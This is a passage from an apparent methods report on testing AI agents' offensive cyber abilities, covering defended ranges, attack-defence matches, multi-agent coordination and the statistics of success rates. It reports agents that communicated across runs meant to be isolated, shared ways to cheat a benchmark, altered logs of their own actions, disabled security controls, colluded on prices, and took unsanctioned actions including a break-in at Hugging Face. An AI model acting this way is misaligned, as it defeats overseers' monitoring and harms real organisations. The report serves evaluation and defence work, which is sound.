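| A | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| B | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| B | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| B | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| B | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 of 15 |
| B | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| B | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The count of "16 of 15" exceeds its total because it includes machines that weren't in the network's original plan. The total for range A is also uncertain. The paper describes about 20 machines there but counts takeovers out of the 13 that the intruder discovered, which is a poor denominator because an intruder that explores less can get a higher percentage. The paper also mentions five undefended sessions on range B but lists only four.

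On range A, the Opus defender seems to have slowed the intruder down. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the attack took three times as long and reached 45% fewer machines. They compare it with the better of the intruder's two undefended sessions. In the other undefended session, the intruder took control of 6 machines, the same number as in the defended session, although several workstations had crashed. Even with the defender present, the intruder gained control of the company's central account system, partly because the defender had left the monitoring software poorly protected.

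The alias2-mini defender made no difference to the number of machines lost on range A. It noticed something suspicious after about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender took about two hours. But it didn't change any passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. Part of its early detection may have been a false alarm, since one of the paper's tables lists the connections it blocked as coming from the monitoring system's own software. The researchers had developed the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them for alias2-mini, so this result is weak evidence about what a small model could do with better instructions.

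Range B is a less clear win for the defence than it appears, because the intruder didn't have the same amount of time in each test. It had about 48 hours in total without a defender, but less than seven hours against Opus 4.6. In the first undefended session, which lasted about as long as the session against alias2-mini, it took over only three machines. The researchers stopped both defended sessions because the intruder was no longer making progress, so more time might not have helped it, but they didn't let it try again in a later session, as they had without a defender.

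The Opus defender detected the intruder after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never detected it. It watched the wrong part of the network and put its blocking rules on its own machine, yet the intruder still took nothing, because the network's existing protections held. So the fact that the intruder also took nothing against the Opus defender doesn't show that the network needed a defender. As with the changing endpoint product discussed earlier, evaluators could easily credit an agent with blocks it had nothing to do with.

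Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in the intruder's success from 41–100% to 0–55%, but those figures aren't comparable. The 41% is for all eight small networks, six of which never had a defender. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines lost on range A divided by the 11 lost without a defender, rather than by the 13 discovered. The summary also omits the defenders' weaker results. The intruder still took 60–70% of the flags against a lone defender on the small networks, and 85% of the machines against alias2-mini on range A.

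The conditions also favoured the defenders. On the professional ranges, they had a 30-minute head start, full documentation of the network and administrators' passwords. The intruder was told to be stealthy but set off thousands of alerts. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a stealthier opponent.

### Fixed controls on 128 tasks

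Most companies already have defences that need no agent to run them. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these defences hinder an intruder that has limited access to a machine and tries to keep that access. After the intruder finishes, the evaluator may revoke its original login, stop programs, restart services or reboot the machine. The intruder succeeds if it still has access and the machine's legitimate services are unharmed.

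The researchers, at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave five agents the same 128 tasks, first with the systems' own security controls off and then with them on. The controls included checks on software signatures and policies that reject unauthorised changes. Each agent had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded.

| Agent | Controls off | Controls on | Fall in percentage points | Share of successes lost |
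|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% | 27.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 40.6% | 10.9% | 29.7 | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% | 24.2 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% | 25.0 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% | 13.3 | 71% |

The five agents lost similar shares of their successes, between two-thirds and three-quarters each. Kimi K2.6's success rate fell by the fewest percentage points, but it had fewer successes to lose.

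This is much stronger evidence than the ten sessions on professional ranges, because each agent made 384 attempts with the controls off and 384 with them on. But counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds overstates the success of an intruder that somebody might notice. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 of the 128 tasks with the controls on, so between 17 and 51 of its 384 attempts succeeded, or 4.4% to 13.3%.

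Chen and colleagues call these controls "active" defences, but in this report's terms they are committed counterparts. They reject forbidden actions and do nothing else. When a control blocked an agent, the agent usually treated the refusal as an ordinary error and tried almost the same thing again. Retrying has no downside against a fixed rule, but a security team would probably notice a long series of refusals. However, some agents disabled a control, and more thorough elicitation might show that they can do so more often.

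### When does a defence count as successful?

In an attack-and-defence match, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each tries to break into the other's while protecting its own. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 of these matches, each 15 minutes long, on the commercial platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

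The attackers got into the other team's machine in 13 of 46 cases, or 28.3%. Whether that makes them better or worse than the defenders depends on the definition of a successful defence:

| A defence succeeds if | Successes |
|---|---|
| The defender fixes at least one weakness | 25 of 46 (54.3%) |
| It also keeps the service fully available | 11 of 46 (23.9%) |
| It does both, and the attacker never gets in | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
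| The attacker never gets in, for whatever reason | 33 of 46 (71.7%) |

Balassone and colleagues use the first three definitions. Defenders did significantly better than attackers under the first, but the advantage disappeared under the other two. The fourth row, which follows from their count of successful attacks, makes the defenders look best, but many of them may simply have faced an attacker that couldn't find a way in.

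The best definition depends on the purpose. The first is lenient, since a defender that fixes one weakness and leaves another open counts as successful. The third is strict about the outcome, but it still credits the defender when the attacker fails on its own. The fourth is the relevant one for claims about the intruder's capability, which depend on how often the intruder gets in. A company choosing a defender would care more about the second and third.

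Balassone and colleagues, two of whom work at Alias Robotics, present the matches as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but there are too few matches to refute it. Under the third definition, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. This interval doesn't account for the way the two teams' results in a match affect each other. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

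The platform's own scoring again produced different results. It awarded points both for breaking in and for keeping services running. In one match, a team earned 100 points by breaking in but lost 100 for interrupted service, which led to a draw. If the scoring had given more or less weight to intrusions relative to outages, one team would have won.

### If the defender improves too

A fixed cyber range stops being a useful test once every strong model can solve it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that adding AI defenders keeps the range difficult without a redesign, because progress in AI improves defenders as well as attackers.

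The argument assumes that models get better at defence about as quickly as they get better at attack. The paper's own results give some reason to doubt this. On the small networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an intruder but defended as well as Opus 4.6, so the two abilities needn't go together. *Beyond Success Rate*, discussed earlier, found that extra spending kept improving offensive results after the strongest models' defensive results had levelled off. A defender may also make a range too difficult. If every intruder scores zero, the test can't separate weak intruders from strong ones, just as a static range can't when every intruder scores 100%.

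Even if the two sides do keep pace, a new problem arises when people compare scores from different years. These success rates are invented:

| | 2026 defender | 2027 defender |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 intruder | 40% | 15% |
| 2027 intruder | 85% | 40% |

A tester who updates the defender every year will report a 40% success rate in both years, even though the new intruder succeeds against the old defender more than twice as often as the old intruder did. That improvement matters to any company that hasn't updated its defences, but readers who see 40% twice may conclude that intruders haven't improved. Both figures are correct, but they don't measure the change in the intruder's capability because the defender changed too.

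If testers kept only the 2026 defender, the score would rise from 40% to 85%, and a company with up-to-date defences might make the opposite mistake and think its own risk had doubled.

The remedy is to test intruders against both a frozen defender and a current one. Results against the frozen defender show how much intruders have improved, and results against the current one show how well they do against today's defences. If the old intruder is still available, running it against the new defender shows how much the defence has improved. In the example, the old intruder's success rate falls from 40% against the old defender to 15% against the new one.

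A frozen defender will eventually become too easy to beat. Before then, the tester can freeze a newer one and run both for a year or two so that the two series of scores overlap. The tester also has to keep everything needed to run the old defender, including the range. Hack The Box has closed the platform that Balassone and colleagues used, so nobody can repeat their matches with newer models.

Using the same model as intruder and defender may also skew the results. The intruder may be unusually good at predicting the defender, or both may overlook the same weakness, which would make the defence look stronger than it is. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues can't tell whether either happened, because Opus 4.6 was the intruder in all their defended runs. Testing each intruder against defenders built on several models would help.

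### What to measure besides success

A defender that reacts to every alarm looks effective on a network where only the intruder is active. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, avoided this problem by adding simulated employees to a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attack program had two hours to reach its goals, about as long as it needed when unopposed. The defender could shut a machine down or disconnect it from the network, and its score combined the harm from the intrusion with the disruption from its own actions.

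A simple rule-based defender blocked the attack but caused much disruption because it acted on every alert. One of the defenders trained by trial and error also stopped the attack, with less harm overall. Five people with experience of analysing logs did best overall, mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms. The group was small, and the study compared defenders rather than intruders, but a test of an intruder also needs to measure the disruption the defender causes, since the intruder may fail only because the defender has shut the company down.

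Detection also needs its own score, because an intruder can get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On evasion tasks, they scored 52% and 51%. A static range that records only whether the agent reaches its goal would not show this difference between the two skills.

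Someone designing a defended test could therefore start with the following list:

- Run the same intruder with no defender, a frozen defender and a current defender. Give it the same starting position, time and budget in each arm, restore the network between runs, and alternate the arms so that a change in the software doesn't affect only one of them.
- Decide the number of runs beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 42 runs in each arm.
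- Leave the alarms on in the undefended arm, even though nobody will answer them. The logs will show when a security team would first have had something to notice.
- Record whether the defender detected the intruder, how long this took, and how long it then took to contain it. Runs without detection belong in the results as "not detected within the time limit", since leaving them out makes the defender look faster than it was.
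- Put simulated employees on the network, and run the defender for a while with no intruder present. Every alarm in those runs is a false one, and the tester can count the machines it cuts off and the working hours lost.
- Check throughout each run that employees can still do essential tasks. Set the minimum service in advance, and report separately any run in which the defender falls below it, even if the intruder got nothing.
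- Have somebody trace each failed attack to the defender, the network's existing protections or the intruder's own mistakes.
- Keep the intruder, the defender and the scoring system on separate machines. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' early runs, the two agents shared a computer, and the intruder found the administrators' passwords in the defender's instructions. Blocked intruders also began to attack the software that hosted the range. A tester who counted such runs as ordinary successes would be measuring a flaw in the test.

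## Testing several agents that act together

In most of the tests described so far, the evaluated agent was a single system. But anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run fifty, and the copies can work together. The evaluated agent may then be a group whose members share one budget.

### When to test a group

A group of agents is worth testing when its members might do something together that none of them could do alone. They can divide a large task, pass on what they find, or copy a method that worked for one of them. They can also run experiments that would be pointless for a lone agent. For example, an agent that crashes its own run gains nothing, but the rest of the group can learn from the crash.

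Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that a group of agents may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and that tests of single agents can't show what a larger group could do.

Groups can also do worse than their members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four copies of a model choose between two options, such as which of two properties to buy. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favour the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, but groups built on the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

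Agents that share findings can also spread errors. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. When this rate was higher, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Larger groups had trouble combining their work. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based game. The 80-agent groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and completed most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference. A group's failure may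 reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of skill at the task, and a newer model may not have the same problem.

### Coordination or a bigger budget?

Ten agents use roughly ten times as many tokens as one, so they should do better even if they never exchange a word, just as one agent does better with ten attempts. If each has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent agents succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A team of ten that succeeds 65% of the time has therefore gained nothing from working together. The figures in this table are invented, except that the second row follows from the first:

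| Arrangement | Total tokens | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 million | 1 hour | 10% |
| Ten independent agents, results pooled | 10 million | 1 hour | 65% |
| Ten coordinating agents | 10 million | 1 hour | 75% |
| One agent with a larger budget | 10 million | 10 hours | 50% |

The team beats the single agent in the first row by 65 percentage points, of which 55 come from using more tokens and only 10 from coordination. The single agent in the last row uses as many tokens as the team, but defenders have ten times as long to notice it. Only the ten independent agents match the team on both tokens and time.

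A tester should run the independent agents rather than calculate their success rate this way, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the game project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If every copy tries the same wrong approach to a task, ten copies do no better than one, and the calculation will overstate what independent agents can achieve.

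The team's token count has to include its messages and the work of any coordinator or reviewer. The team and the independent agents need the same tools and the same freedom to choose where to look. The tester also needs a rule for pooling the independent agents' results. If the task is to reach a file, one success is enough. If it is to answer a question, ten agents may give several different answers, and the tester has to pick one by a method such as a majority vote. If it is to find as many flaws as possible, the tester should count each distinct flaw once.

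### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic compared coordinating and independent agents on a search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an intruder could exploit. The coordinating group had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview:

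| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Core directories |

Anthropic concludes that within the core directories, the group and the independent agents seem comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The group looks three times as efficient overall, but roughly half of its findings were outside those directories, where the independent agents weren't looking.

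"Comparable" is a fairly loose description. The group found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so in its first 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 32 in the core directories, compared with the independent agents' 21. This gap may be due to chance, since each method was run only once. But the group also spent some of those tokens searching outside the core directories, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate advantage from coordination.

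Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 findings in common. However, the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, so the group found more than half of them (12).

A fairer version of the experiment would give the independent agents 27 million tokens and let them search all of each project. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the group's larger total came from the forum and how much from being free to look in more places. Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and it predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search.

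### Speed and linked findings

Anderson accepts that the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token, but thinks real attacks benefit more from running agents in parallel and coordinating them. An agent working alone can find a flaw that lies entirely within its own part of the code. In a real attack, several agents can do more before defenders respond. One agent can also tell another what kind of flaw to look for, which may help them combine flaws from different places.

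The argument about speed also applies to independent agents, since they work in parallel too. It is a good reason to match time in the comparison, but it doesn't show that coordination helps.

The argument about combining findings is stronger. Suppose an attack requires two pieces of information, and each agent finds each piece with probability 0.3. A lone agent finds both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If ten agents work independently, the chance that at least one finds both is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. If they share what they find, each piece needs to be found by only one member of the group, and the probability rises to (1 − 0.7¹⁰)², or 94%. If the attack requires only one piece, the probability is 97% whether or not the agents share.

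Anthropic's result comes from a search for separate flaws, which resembles the one-piece case, so it is weak evidence about attacks that need several linked findings. But the calculation assumes that sharing takes no resources and that agents recognise which findings matter, which the groups choosing between two options often failed to do. Anderson reports no experiment that measures the benefit.

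The size of the benefit also depends on what "pooled" means. If a human attacker reads the notes of all ten independent agents after the run, the attacker will also have both pieces 94% of the time, but later. A tester should therefore say whether the comparison pools only finished results or partial findings as well. Delay matters most on a defended range, so it would make sense there to count successes that come before the defenders first contain an intruder.

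### What developers test

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 tests two ways of organising a group of agents. In the first, five or ten agents all see the task and can message each other, and one of them acts as lead. In the second, a lead agent can create any number of helpers, and each helper sees only the lead's instructions. Every agent has a limit of one million tokens.

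One test, BrowseComp, requires agents to find hard-to-find information on the web. The team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens. The team's combined limit was also 10 million tokens, which makes this a better comparison than most. However, the team and the single agent may not have used the same number of tokens, and Anthropic reports that costs rose with the number of agents. Anthropic estimated the speeds from token counts and the time taken by tools.

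In the other test, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that they can run. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. In this test, the team's total budget was five times the single agent's, and Anthropic attributes the gain in speed to working concurrently and using more tokens. Neither test compares a team with independent agents whose results the tester pools, so the scores can't isolate the benefit of coordination.

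Both are tests of general skill. Anthropic says its assessment of catastrophic risks begins with evaluations of individual models, so the card's group tests mainly help to show how good the model is at teamwork.

Anderson claims that, apart from these tests, the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards is Vending-Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing vending machines. He is right that the Opus 5 card contains some basic group tests. Its table of contents has no entry for Vending-Bench, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on it. What he says about other developers' cards is harder to assess, because he doesn't list the ones he examined. His claim also covers only system cards, and Anthropic published its work with 45 agents elsewhere.

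### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs created Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can keep a business going through a long series of decisions, co-founder Lukas Petersson explained in a talk described by AI Engineer (2026). The agent starts with $500 and spends a simulated year negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. Its score is its final bank balance.

In the Arena version, each agent has its own machine at the same location, according to Andon's description in Futurism. The agents can email each other, trade and send money. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

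These balances measure how each agent did against those particular rivals. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a business alone, and its lower Arena balance doesn't mean its business skills got worse. The balances also don't measure what the agents could do as a group. A tester interested in price-fixing could compare the agents' combined profits with what the same agents earn when they can't communicate.

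Andon also recorded that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports. These counts would be easier to interpret alongside the number of truces each model agreed to, since an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. That is evidence about propensity, because the agents' instructions left them free to compete honestly.

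Cutting off communication may not be enough to prevent collusion. In a simpler pricing game with three to eight sellers, Anthropic found that agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

### Runs that were meant to be separate

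Testers can also test a group of agents by accident, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluation used a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the agents without its product safeguards and kept them in a highly isolated environment. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other.

About 1,200 of them communicated anyway. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Around 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

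The agents shared methods for cheating on the benchmark, and some with identical tasks formed teams. One agent became a major coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so the others could learn from the result, and several crashed or ended their own runs.

METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. This is some of the best evidence that groups can have capabilities their members lack, but it doesn't measure the gain from coordination, because nobody ran the same number of isolated agents for comparison. METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents still hadn't found the general method they wanted for fooling the scoring system.

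AISI had a similar problem with agents that ran at different times. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. One agent left behind accounts, public messages offering to collaborate and other material, which later agents found and used. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found that they had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

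### What contact does to a success rate

A success rate is normally calculated on the assumption that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. Contact between runs can change both the rate and what it means.

Suppose 100 agents attempt the same task, and each would solve it alone with probability 0.02. If they work separately, about two will succeed. Now suppose the first agent to find the solution can pass it to all the others in time. The probability that at least one agent finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and then all 100 succeed. The expected success rate rises from 2% to about 87%, although no agent has become better at finding the solution. If the tester repeated the exercise, the score would be 100% most of the time and 0% otherwise.

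This score is far too high as a measure of what a lone agent can do. The exercise also counts as only one trial of a group of 100 agents, so a tester who wants to make a claim about such groups needs to run several separate ones. Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model in a test that gave the three agents in each group conflicting instructions about the same software, and found that 98% of the Mythos 5 groups ended in a truce.

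Contact usually has a weaker effect than in the example. If runs come in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then n runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100/5.5, or about 18. A confidence interval that assumes 100 independent runs would be much too narrow.

The AISI incident shows how this can mislead. Ten runs included unsanctioned actions: one run of GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The resulting 21% rate for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would misbehave, because AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

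Contact between agents can also lower scores. When an OpenAI agent ruined its own run to help the others, the benchmark would have recorded a failure even if the agent could have solved its task.

Discarding the affected runs won't necessarily fix the result. Many of the agents that joined the exchange at OpenAI had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible. Removing their runs would leave easier tasks, so the success rate would be too high for the benchmark as a whole.

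### Detecting contact

Restoring the network between runs removes what earlier agents left on it, but agents can also make contact outside the network or while running at the same time. Information may pass between runs through any service that several of them can write to, or any public website they can all reach. Testers can check for this by hiding a different random string in each run and searching every log for strings from other runs. Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of contact, since 18 agents can choose the same name without copying each other.

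Contact between agents may also show in the scores. A tester can run some agents one at a time, with nothing left over from earlier runs, and compare their success rate with that of the main batch. A success rate that climbs from the first run to the last is another warning sign. Testers should randomize the order of the models, because otherwise the model that goes last will benefit most from whatever the others left behind.

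Reading the agents' own logs is useful but may miss a good deal. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It found that agents had altered the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, in what seemed to be small tests, and it can't rule out that it missed other changes. Testers therefore need a second record, such as a log of network traffic, on a machine that the agents can't reach.

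AISI discovered its incident through such a record. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now adding such monitoring and tightening controls on internet access. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't.

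## What a result supports

Even when testers keep their runs separate, luck can make an agent look better or worse than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in 12 runs out of 12, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

### How much chance can explain

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Statisticians construct it so that, over many experiments, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end *L* is the rate at which 12 straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

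L¹² = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. These are the exact intervals for some results on AISI's ranges, plus two rows of failures for comparison:

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% |
| 11 of 11 (GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy) | 72% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Claude Mythos, The Last Ones) | 26% to 88% |
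| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones) | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |

If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run counted as a failure, its interval would be 62% to 99.8%. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the agent. Testers need to check the cause of each interruption, though, because an intruder can crash a server, and runs that end that way are part of the result.

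A count of zero successes means little without the number of attempts. Help Net Security and Mathur both report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but neither gives the number of runs. If it failed three out of three, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still reach 71%.

Showing that an agent can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it almost never does. A tester needs 14 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 80%, since 0.8¹⁴ is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a success, since 0.95⁵⁹ is also just under 0.05, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299 such runs.

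At GPT-6 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $25,000 and take 105 days if the tester ran them one after another. Even a success rate below 5% may not be very reassuring. If attempts are independent, an intruder that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting into at least one of 50 similar networks.

Comparisons are expensive too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many runs in each arm:

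n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a defender cuts the success rate from 50% to 30%, detecting the drop takes 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 runs with the defender and 90 without. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes about 385 of each. With 12 of each, a tester would usually miss even the larger drop, so finding no significant difference would be a poor reason to conclude that the defender didn't help.

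### Twelve runs on one network

All of these intervals apply only to repeat runs of the same agent against the same counterpart on the same network, not to other networks or defenders.

Suppose the outcome depends only on the network, so that an agent always gets into some networks and never into others. Twelve successes on one network then count as a single observation, and the 95% interval for the share of networks the agent can get into runs from 2.5% to 100%. Twelve successes on twelve networks drawn at random would give an interval of 74% to 100%.

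Usually both the network and luck matter. If a tester makes N runs in total, divided equally among K randomly chosen defenders, the standard error (the typical size of the error) in the average success rate is

√(s²/K + w/N)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the agent's true success rate from one defender to another, and *w* is the average variance between runs against the same defender. Suppose the average success rate is 50% and *s* is 30 percentage points, which makes *w* 0.16. This is what a budget of 120 runs buys:

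| Defenders | Runs against each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30 points |
| 4 | 30 | 15 points |
| 12 | 10 | 9 points |
| 120 | 1 | 5 points |

With one defender, even a million runs would leave the error at 30 points. Building a second defender costs much more than running the first one again, which is probably why so many tests have only one. The formula also assumes that defenders are drawn at random from those that matter, but testers mostly use the ones they can build or buy.

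### From one defence to another

Without a random sample of defences, a tester has to use results against one defence to infer results against another. This works if one defence is strictly stronger, meaning every attack that beats it also beats the other.

| The agent's result | Against a weaker defence | Against a stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
| Can succeed | Can succeed there too | Unknown |
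| Can't succeed, whatever it tries | Unknown | Can't succeed there either |

An agent that succeeds on an undefended network may fail against a team that responds, and an agent that fails against an excellent team may still beat a careless one.

Real defences often can't be ranked this way. In the earlier example with two attacks, hardening was better against one and monitoring against the other, so neither defence was stronger in the strict sense. Adding a defender to a network can even help the intruder, as it did when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' intruder found the administrators' passwords in the defender's instructions. A tester can get closer to a strict order by starting with the strongest version of a network and removing one control at a time, as long as no removal also takes away something the intruder could have used.

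### How officials read Zero Energy

AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. One reason was that the two models carried out original, experimental security research on their own, behaviour AISI hadn't seen before.

The success rate was already 100%, so "floor" has to refer to something else, such as how fast the models could work or how hard a network they could beat. The result also isn't a floor for every setting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. A router error also let the models skip the outer machines, so 100% isn't a floor for the network AISI meant to build.

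Peter Haigh of the NCSC read the results more cautiously in a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As Infosecurity Magazine reports, he warned against treating them as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also declined to infer that a model could evade a capable security team. Both inferences would extend a result obtained against a weaker defence to a stronger one.

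He was more willing to draw a conclusion about less secure networks. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Help Net Security quotes his judgement that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This claim is much weaker than one about any hardened organisation, because it needs only some networks to be vulnerable. It also relies on the NCSC's knowledge of companies' usual security practices, which the test couldn't have shown.

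The inference still isn't certain. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. A typical company's network is therefore different in kind and perhaps also weaker, so "perhaps likely" seems about right.

Haigh also expects such attacks to be detectable, though this helps only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A rough calculation shows how much time could matter. Assume that a defender is equally likely to notice the intruder in any hour and that noticing it ends the attack. If the attack takes *T* hours and detection takes *D* hours on average, the attack succeeds with probability e^(−T/D). Using the two models' median times:

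| Average time to detection | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | 100% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 53% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 0.5% |

The detection times are invented, and a model might work more quietly and slowly if told that someone was watching. But two models with the same perfect score on an unstaffed network could perform very differently against a team that responds.

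### "Fully hardened" targets

In September 2026, Irregular published its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, conducted with OpenAI. It found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every completed run.

These findings are compatible because the two organisations tested different things. Irregular's main suite, FrontierCyber, sets a security objective on current commercial software or hardware, with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy is a network of many machines on which AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections and introduced an error in the router.

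Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

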